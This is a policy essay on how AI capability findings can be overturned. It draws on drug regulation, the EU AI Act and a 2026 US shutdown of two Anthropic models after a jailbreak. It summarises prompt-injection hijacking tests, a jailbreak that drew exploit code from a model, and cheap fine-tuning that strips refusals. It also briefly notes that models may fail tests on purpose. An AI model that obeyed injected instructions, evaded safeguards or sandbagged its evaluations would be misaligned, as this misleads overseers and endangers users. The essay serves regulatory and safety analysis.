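The FDA acted against Tavneos after learning of a result the sponsor had not disclosed. A finding that an AI model falls below a capability threshold can prove wrong even when the developer has hidden nothing, because testers see only what their methods bring out. If better methods reveal a dangerous ability, someone needs the power to put the model under stricter rules. EU law gives that power to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The United States has no comparable law, and in June 2026 its government forced two models offline by sending their developer a private letter about export licences.

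### Why a clean test can miss an ability

Testers may make too few attempts to detect a capability. After ten failures in a row, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, just as a drug could still be harmful after a small trial finds no harm.

They may also give the model too little to work with. A model that can only write text will fail at jobs where it needs to run code, read the error message and try again. Developers address this with scaffolding, software that gives a model tools, keeps its notes and breaks long jobs into steps. Scaffolding can sharply change the result of a long task. If an attack on a computer network takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole attack in 11% of attempts. If better scaffolding raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will complete the attack in 60% of attempts.

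A model can also perform better with more computing at run time, since it can reason for longer and explore more approaches. Fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small set of examples, can teach a model a skill or remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Testers who count a refusal as a failure to do the task measure the model's safeguards instead of its ability. A model may also perform below its ability in a test, so its score understates the danger.

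### Scores that rose on a second test

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its researchers hid malicious instructions in material an AI agent would read, such as emails, and counted how often the agent followed them. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best attack from an existing public test worked 11% of the time. Specialists then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, and the best one worked 81% of the time. When the researchers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. These tests measured a weakness in the model rather than a dangerous ability, but a developer that had relied on the 11% figure would have badly underestimated that weakness.

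In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an openly available model at solving hacking puzzles. They limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end chip, which cost less than $40 to rent. They tried several methods, including more attempts, revised prompts and training the model on its own successful solutions. Within that budget, they could raise the model's success rate by more than 40% of its starting value, which is equivalent to going from 50 solved puzzles to more than 70.

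In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute varied how much computing models could use. One test was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. The gains showed no sign of levelling off.

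These tests suggest how much margin a developer should leave below a capability threshold. If stronger elicitation can raise a score by half, a model that scores 60% of the threshold value will stay below it, while a model at 80% will cross. The tests do not prove any official finding wrong, because none of them decided whether a model had crossed a company's threshold.

### Wrong from the start, or overtaken by new tools

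A capability finding was wrong from the start if testers could have brought out the ability with methods available at the time. The 11% hijacking result was misleading in this way, because the specialists needed only better-written attacks, which someone could have tried earlier. Other findings are correct when the developer makes them, but a later invention makes them outdated. For example, new scaffolding might let an old model finish tasks that it could not have finished with any software available at the time.

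A tester can find out which has happened by repeating the original test on the same weights with the original methods. If the score is the same, the tester adds one change at a time and checks when each became available. This works only if the developer has kept the weights, the prompts and a record of the computing power used. Falling prices will also make some cases hard to classify. A run that costs $50,000 at a model's release and $500 two years later was possible at release, but hardly anyone would have paid for it then.

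The reason a finding was overturned affects what to check next. If the developer tested poorly, its findings on other models from the same period are suspect. If the cause was a new tool, the developer may have done nothing wrong, but models from every company may need retesting. In both cases, users now have access to the capability, so the developer has equal reason to add safeguards quickly. Similarly, drug law accepts new test methods as grounds for withdrawing approval and does not require the FDA to show that anyone made a mistake.

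### How the EU classifies a model

The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, by whether they pose "systemic risk" rather than by the developers' capability thresholds. Systemic risk is risk that could affect the whole EU market or society. Article 51, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

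By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and would exceed it with 17 trillion tokens.

The largest models from the leading developers almost certainly exceed this figure, so they are in the stricter class whatever their developers' tests have found. The Act requires their providers, the companies that put them on the market, to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If a finding that one of these models was below a capability threshold were overturned, the provider's duties to address the risk would change, but the model's legal class would not. Reclassification matters more for smaller models that prove unexpectedly capable. The presumption is based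 only on the computing used in training, so a user who runs a model with ten times as much computing does not change its status.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the test for high-impact capabilities. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject a poorly supported argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, after considering a wider list of criteria that includes benchmark results, how independently the model works, which tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. Repeating a test with stronger elicitation could provide useful evidence on several of these criteria.

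A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

Fine-tuned copies fit less easily into this scheme. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Eight hours of fine-tuning on one chip would be far below that threshold, even if it made the model much better at hacking.

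### Alerts, evaluations and recalls

Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can start a review by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. It must explain its reasons, and the Commission can decide not to act. A university team that overturned a developer's finding could not issue an alert itself, but it could take its results to the panel.

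Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can demand the necessary access, including to source code. The Office can use these evaluations to investigate a model already in the systemic-risk class, or to check whether any provider is complying with the Act when the provider's documents are not enough to tell.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products customers already have. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, except in urgent cases. If the provider then fails to comply, the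 Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July that year, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited uses and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that "nothing already in force was rolled back". The rules on classifying general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

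### When a company misclassifies its own system

The Act also regulates AI systems, the products that companies build on models. It treats a system as high-risk if it is intended for a sensitive purpose such as screening job applicants. A provider can exempt its own system if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task. Article 80 lets a national authority overturn that judgment, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

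Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts CVs into folders, and the company classifies the tool as clerical. An authority might find that recruiters reject everyone in one folder without reading further, and conclude that the tool influences who gets hired. The authority would be correcting the company's decision about its own product, much as a regulator might correct a developer's finding that its model is below a threshold. But the authority needs evidence of how people use the tool, and does not have to bring out a hidden ability.

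The amendments delayed the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, so an authority that overturns a classification before then will have little to enforce. When the same provider developed both the model and the system, the AI Office alone is responsible for oversight, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

### The American order and the June shutdown

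On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also provides no procedure for a model that officials judge to be below the threshold but that later proves to be above it.

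A week later, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

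Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower trick that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

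On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

### The grounds for the shutdown

The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relies on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a rule covering goods at risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

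Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain which intelligence uses the models would serve, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, and he restricted foreigners from every country.

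The legal basis was also untested. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department's export office advised that using software over the internet is not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government's authority was at least plausible, with the strongest case for controlling the weights themselves, which ordinary users of Fable 5 never received. One of Anthropic's customers sued the government on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

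Anthropic had warned that its Mythos models were unusually good at hacking and had kept the version with fewer safeguards from the public, so no one had overturned a below-threshold finding. The dispute was over whether Fable 5's safeguards kept users from accessing this hacking ability. In drug terms, this was closer to a failure of the restrictions on a drug known to be dangerous than to the discovery of a new side effect.

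Administration officials and Anthropic described the failure differently. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic gave other models the examples from Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, even the older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

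Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the examples in the report gave attackers little they did not already have. It is weaker evidence about the trick, because a few easy examples do not show how much a determined attacker could have got out of Fable 5. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the answer. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers later gave the order little support.

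The Commerce Department has since said that it relied on more than Amazon's report. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export office, told a House committee in July that it acted on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his office had done the analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that no such review was required.

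### Unstated standards

Juan Londoño (2026) criticised the episode in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Londoño dislikes the FDA's approval system and does not want a similar one for AI, but he thought the shutdown was worse in some ways, because the FDA has to follow an established process and tie its decisions to specific risks. A company can challenge an FDA decision, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

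According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or take the model down, and that the company refused. Sacks defended the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. Sources close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

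Some outsiders also accept that the government may have had a real concern. Mayer Brown called the worldwide restriction unprecedented but thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for fearing foreign military use. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is otherwise very critical, grants that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

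A government that learns of a serious flaw in a widely used model cannot always wait for a hearing. On speed, the Commerce Department did much better than the FDA, which took years over each of its contested withdrawals. But an agency can act quickly without keeping its reasons secret. When the FDA suspended the licence for the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq, it acted immediately and told the public which harms had prompted the decision. Lutnick could have published a short account of what the jailbreak allowed, without the technical details, so that outside experts could judge whether it justified the shutdown.

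Kessler told the committee that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the procedure in the executive order. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that officials had cleared a broad launch. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether developers could share models with foreign governments. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would set rules for restricting a model, including what the government would have to prove.

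There is also no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could obtain the technique. A shared scale would have shown where the two sides disagreed about Fable 5, though it would not have ended the argument.

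### What switching off a model can achieve

Anthropic could obey the order within hours because users send requests to models running on computers it controls. A company that hosts its models this way can shut one off, limit it to vetted customers or add a safeguard for everyone at once. It can also divert only the risky requests, as Anthropic now does when Fable 5 blocks a request and the weaker Opus 4.8 receives it instead. Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, so if a later test revealed a dangerous ability, it could search the past month's data for people who had used that ability.

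Shutting off a hosted model leaves some of the danger. Users keep any instructions or code it has already given them. Rivals may have trained their own models on its answers (distillation). Similar abilities may also be available in other models. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights.

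Once a developer has published a model's weights, a later correction can achieve much less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that no one can recall such a model, and that users can bypass its safeguards by fine-tuning it. The Commission could use Article 93 to order a recall, but the provider could not disable the copies on other people's computers. The provider could stop offering downloads and warn users, and hosting companies could stop running the model for customers. According to Joe Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), export controls can still help if they target the right points. These steps would deter casual users more than the determined attackers who worry regulators most.

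A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to do its hardest testing first, including the fine-tuning that an attacker might try. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned version still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. This was a much stronger test than trying the model as released, but it covered only the methods OpenAI knew in 2025, and the company cannot take the weights back if someone finds a better method.

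## The evidence needed to overturn a capability finding

Anyone who finds a better way to test a model still has to convince its developer or a regulator that the earlier finding was wrong. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval once the evidence no longer supports it, without proving that the drug is dangerous. American law has no such rule for AI models, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would divide the burden of proof in very different ways.

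### Proving that a model has an ability

Researchers usually need a comparison group to prove that a drug causes heart attacks, and doctors argued for years about the rofecoxib trial VIGOR because it had no placebo group. Proving that a model has an ability is easier. If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software, evaluators don't need a comparison group to confirm that it can. One success that others can reproduce outweighs many failures, because the failures show only that those methods did not work.

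The tester still has to rule out other explanations. The answer may have been in the model's training data, which Carpenter and Ezell list among the reasons tests mislead. A person may have steered the model past the hard part, or the grading software may have accepted an answer that would fail in practice. Another team can check for these mistakes by giving the model new versions of the task, without help, and trying out what it produces. A memorised answer can still be dangerous, because a model that reproduces a weapon recipe helps a user as much as one that works it out, unless the user could easily have found the recipe elsewhere.

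It is harder to infer from a single task that a model has reached a capability threshold. If a model correctly plans one laboratory procedure, that shows only that it can plan that procedure. Anthropic's weapons threshold depends on whether the model could significantly help an undergraduate make a weapon, which is a matter of judgment. Most disputes about a reproducible result will probably be about that judgment.

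### Measuring how much danger the ability adds

A model's ability adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Researchers need comparison groups to test this. They can randomly assign people to attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task, either with the model or with only the tools they already had.

OpenAI ran an early study of this kind in January 2024 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. People with GPT-4 and the internet scored slightly higher than people with only the internet, but chance could explain the difference.

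Small studies will often be inconclusive. Suppose 25 of 100 people finish a task using a search engine and 30 of another 100 finish it using a model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points worse with the model to 17 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group, as many as in a large drug trial.

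The result also depends on what the researchers compare the model with. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. This comparison is a fair test of what one model adds, but it can hide a gradual increase. If each of ten new models raises an amateur's chance of success by two percentage points over the previous one, every developer can truthfully report a small effect while the total rises by 20 points. Drug researchers have the same worry about non-inferiority trials, because each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before. Comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year would reveal the total increase.

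These studies take months. A developer that has confirmed a dangerous ability should add safeguards without waiting for the results, which can later help it decide how strict the safeguards need to be and how long to keep them.

### How much a positive second test should count

Many tests produce a score instead of an undeniable demonstration, and the score can be too high or too low. An example with invented numbers shows how much a positive result should change a regulator's mind.

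Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are above a threshold, and that the first test detects 60% of these and never raises a false alarm. The 40 it misses pass along with the 900 models below the threshold, so a model that passes still has a 4.3% chance (40 in 940) of being above it.

Testers then run a better test on all the models that passed. It detects 90% of dangerous models but raises a false alarm for 5% of the others, so it flags 36 of the 40 dangerous models and 45 of the 900 others. A flagged model has a 44% chance (36 in 81) of being above the threshold. This is about ten times the chance before the second test, but the original finding is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The table also shows the results of rechecking the flagged models with a third, equally accurate test.

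| Results so far | Models above the threshold | Models below it | Chance that a model is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| First test negative | 40 | 900 | 4.3% |
| Second test positive | 36 | 45 | 44% |
| Third test also positive | about 32 | about 2 | 94% |
| Third test negative | about 4 | about 43 | 8% |

These figures assume that the tests make mistakes for unrelated reasons. If the second team uses the first team's prompts and software, it will tend to miss the same models. Suppose it detects only 10 of the 40 dangerous models and still raises 45 false alarms. A model that tests positive then has an 18% chance of being dangerous, instead of 44%. A negative result lowers the chance only from 4.3% to 3.4%, whereas an independent test would lower it to 0.5%.

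Hiring a different company to run the test does not guarantee this kind of independence, especially if the developer chooses the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems rely entirely on tests run by developers or by assessors they select. This slightly overstates the case, because government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models, though usually with the developer's cooperation. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the White House's AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

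The starting figure matters at least as much as independence. If 1% of models are above the threshold, the same two results give a 7% chance that the tested model is, but if 30% are, the chance is 76%. Drug regulators can look up how often earlier drugs succeeded at the same stage, but AI developers have tested too few comparable models to have a reliable starting figure. Two careful experts could therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

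### When to add safeguards, retest or reclassify

A regulator does not have to be sure that a model is dangerous before acting. Suppose that stricter filters and access checks would cost the developer and its users $5 million during the month it takes to run another test. These safeguards are worth having if the harm they would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the model is above the threshold, exceeds $5 million. They would have to prevent about $11 million of harm if that chance is 44%, and nearly $120 million if it is 4.3%. A positive second test can therefore justify temporary safeguards that nobody would have demanded at release.

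Full reclassification is usually more disruptive than temporary safeguards, because it can bind a developer for years and force customers to find a replacement. If a regulator reclassified models that each had a 44% chance of belonging in the stricter category, most of them (45 of 81) would not belong there. Another independent test would raise that chance to 94% or lower it to 8%, so it makes sense to add temporary safeguards, run the test and reclassify the model if the result is positive. If the result is negative, the developer could reasonably lift the safeguards but should first find out what set off the alarm, because 8% is still almost twice the risk it accepted at release.

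Sometimes a retest is enough and temporary safeguards aren't needed, for instance when the chance that the model has the capability has risen only to 7% and the possible harm is modest. A regulator can reclassify the model immediately if testers have a reproducible demonstration that clearly meets the threshold. If the false alarm rate is perhaps one in 1,000, a single positive result raises the chance from 4.3% to 98%. A developer about to publish a model's weights should treat even a 44% chance as a reason to stop, because it can't add safeguards to copies on other people's computers.

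This reasoning can be abused, because a large enough imagined disaster makes even a tiny chance seem to justify any restriction. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrific imagined result should not by itself lead to the most restrictive response, and that regulators should also consider how people would respond to the danger. A regulator can guard against this mistake by requiring some evidence that the model has the capability and by estimating the harm for a stated period and kind of misuse.

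### Benchmarks and surrogate endpoints

A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, plays much the same role in AI as a surrogate endpoint does in drug trials. A model's score on virology questions might predict whether the model would help someone make a weapon, just as a smaller tumour might predict a longer life.

Cancer researchers can check a surrogate measure by waiting to see how long patients live. In the accelerated approvals that Liu and colleagues sampled, the surrogate was right in about half of the indications with results. Nobody can run the equivalent trial for a weapons benchmark, because the outcome to be measured would be an attack. Researchers can get closer by testing whether beginners complete harmless laboratory work with a model's help, but that is still a surrogate. Hacking is easier to study, since testers can build a realistic network and let the model attack it.

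The main risk of a surrogate endpoint is that it makes a drug look better than it is, but a benchmark can either overstate or understate a model's danger. A model may answer every written question and still be useless to a beginner whose cell culture has died. A dangerous model may also look harmless because it refuses the questions or lacks the tools to answer them.

Unlike a tumour, a model can also learn the test, since developers may accidentally train it on the benchmark's questions. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the possibility that training encourages advanced models to behave well in tests but not in real use. In a capability test, "behaving well" could mean failing a dangerous task on purpose, so a low score is weak evidence of safety and should not overturn a reproducible demonstration of the capability. A high score on a good benchmark may still justify temporary safeguards.

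The AI Now Institute considers the FDA's approach to endpoints worth copying. FDA staff and the company agree on what a trial will measure for each disease, which lets the agency adjust the evidence it asks for without letting the company choose its own measure of success. An AI regulator could likewise agree with a developer on a benchmark and the score that would trigger stricter rules. It would have to replace the benchmark more often than the FDA replaces its endpoints, because models soon reach the top score on any fixed benchmark.

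### Repeat tests and confirmatory trials

A scheduled repeat test of an AI model resembles the confirmatory trial that follows an accelerated drug approval, but the trial usually measures something new, such as whether patients live longer, while the repeat test generally looks for the same ability with better methods. A repeat test can show that the first finding was wrong, but a below-threshold finding always remains somewhat provisional because someone may later invent a better method. The FDA, by contrast, can convert an accelerated approval to an ordinary one after a successful trial.

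Careless testing also tends to hurt a drug's sponsor but help an AI developer. Poor measurement in a placebo-controlled trial tends to hide a drug's real benefit, while a careless repeat test of an AI model tends to miss the capability found earlier. A regulator would therefore need to set the date of the repeat test and the minimum effort it requires, including the computing budget, the tools and any fine-tuning.

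A fixed date for retesting a model would work better if combined with triggers, such as a large fall in the price of running the model or a jump in the scores of similar models. A drug sponsor can estimate how long it will take to recruit patients and count deaths, but new scaffolding for a model can appear at any time.

Drug sponsors have missed deadlines for post-marketing studies, so even a firm schedule does not ensure that the work gets done. A developer would have fewer excuses for a late repeat test, which needs no patients and should therefore be quicker than most of those studies.

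### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most in the 44% case. The developer loses if it must show that its model is below the threshold, but the government loses on the same evidence if it must meet the usual standard in American civil courts and show that the model is more likely than not above the threshold.

Anthropic took on the burden of proof itself in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it had designed for models above its weapons threshold. The company had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one company trial, people who used the model to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic described the safeguards as precautionary and provisional. OpenAI made a similar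 choice two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability despite lacking definitive evidence.

This precautionary rule suits tests that can miss a lot, but it needs a limit. No test can completely rule out an ability, so a developer that takes "cannot rule out" literally would have to put every capable model in the stricter category, and the categories would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest. By February 2026, Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research. A workable rule would state the acceptable remaining chance that a model has the ability, for instance 1% for weapons and more for lesser harms. The first test in the example leaves a 4.3% chance, so under that limit it could not clear any model for weapons. The company can also drop the rule whenever it wants.

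Several bills in Congress would put part of this into law, though none has passed.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who has to persuade whom |
|---|---|---|
| Drug law | In force | The sponsor must show that the drug works. Later, the FDA must show that the evidence no longer supports the approval |
| Precaution, as with Claude Opus 4 | Company policy | The developer must rule out the ability to avoid stricter safeguards |
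| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | The developer must win approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed in the House | Outside assessors check the developer, and the government can block a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked, under revision | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |

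Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill most closely resembles drug law before approval, because a developer with weak evidence has to wait. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles advanced models. But a licence given before release does not settle what happens when a later test contradicts it, so the standard for blocking a model already in use matters more in that case.

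Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three congressional proposals. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations instead. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government could act quickly on a clear danger but would have few ordinary tools for a 44% case.

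The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which makes a finding harder to overturn because nobody has agreed on what the new evidence must show. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original FRONTIER bill from July scaled its duties to the size of the developer. According to a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, coverage is tied to large spending on AI research and development. A rule based on spending could miss a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous, which is the kind of case reclassification is meant to handle.

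Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would put the heaviest burden on the government. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from an outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

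Under Anthropic's draft, even the 94% case might fail, because the Commerce Department could prove that a model had a dangerous ability and still be unable to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Drug law uses a similar standard, "imminent hazard", only for emergency suspensions, whereas the draft would make something like it the only standard.

Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved, because the Commerce Department had shut off two of its models in June without publishing its reasons. A judge would have made the department explain its decision. But a court can require an explanation without also requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

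The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If this competition lowered the first test's detection rate from 60% to 20%, a model that passed would have an 8% chance of being above the threshold instead of 4.3%, but the government would have to meet the same burden to act against it.

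### Where Carpenter and Ezell see a poor fit

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's system works because of conditions that AI does not yet meet. The FDA can identify the product, see the tests, measure the risks and stop firms from selling drugs without approval. Three of their objections concern the evidence for reclassification.

A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took it. Companies update their AI models, however, and users fine-tune them or connect them to new tools. A hundred tests on each of ten versions may give a regulator weaker evidence than a thousand tests on one. It is also unclear when a changed model becomes a new one that needs its own capability finding.

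This objection is right about pooled evidence, but a finding can still be precise. The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions of use, and a developer can likewise state which weights, tools and computing budget its finding covers. A demonstration then overturns the finding for that exact model. Testers can check closely related models by running the same task on them, which costs far less than a new drug trial. The definition is hardest to apply when thousands of people modify a published model and nobody knows which copies have gained the ability.

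Carpenter and Ezell's second objection is deep uncertainty, and they regard the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the greatest obstacle. Carpenter's earlier solo draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explains that drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for and can estimate their likelihood. For example, researchers have studied liver damage for decades and have standard ways of measuring it. With AI, experts may be unable to assign a probability to a harm, or even to imagine it. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem to regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

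Deep uncertainty weakens the original finding more than it weakens the evidence against it. A below-threshold finding depends on an estimate of what the tests could have missed, which a reproducible demonstration does not need, and nobody can justify a number like the 10% starting figure in the example. But thresholds cover only dangers that someone has already thought of, so a model could pass every test and still cause a new kind of harm. Regulators therefore need incident reports to learn of such harms, and the power to act on dangers that no threshold covers.

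The third objection is that AI risks can spread. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, and that person can accept the risk for a possible benefit. A stolen or misused model can harm people who never used it, in countries whose governments never cleared it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules would matter much more for AI than for drugs. They also point out that a failed drug can sit safely on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model or build a similar one.

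The FDA can let reports of injuries accumulate because each patient's injury is separate. With a biological weapon, the first confirmed case might be the disaster that the threshold was meant to prevent. This is a strong argument against waiting for harm as evidence. It also supports testing models before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would require. A single country's decision can still be useful, since a regulator with authority over the developer can restrict a hosted model for users everywhere.

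Carpenter and Ezell do not claim these obstacles are permanent. In 1906, Congress gave the federal government power to remove bad drugs from the market, but drugmakers did not have to prove their products worked until 1962. The science of clinical trials developed in between. Carpenter also suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, and so easier to experiment with. The government lifted the June shutdown within three weeks, which fits this idea. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning slowly from mistakes is dangerous if one of the mistakes is a catastrophe.

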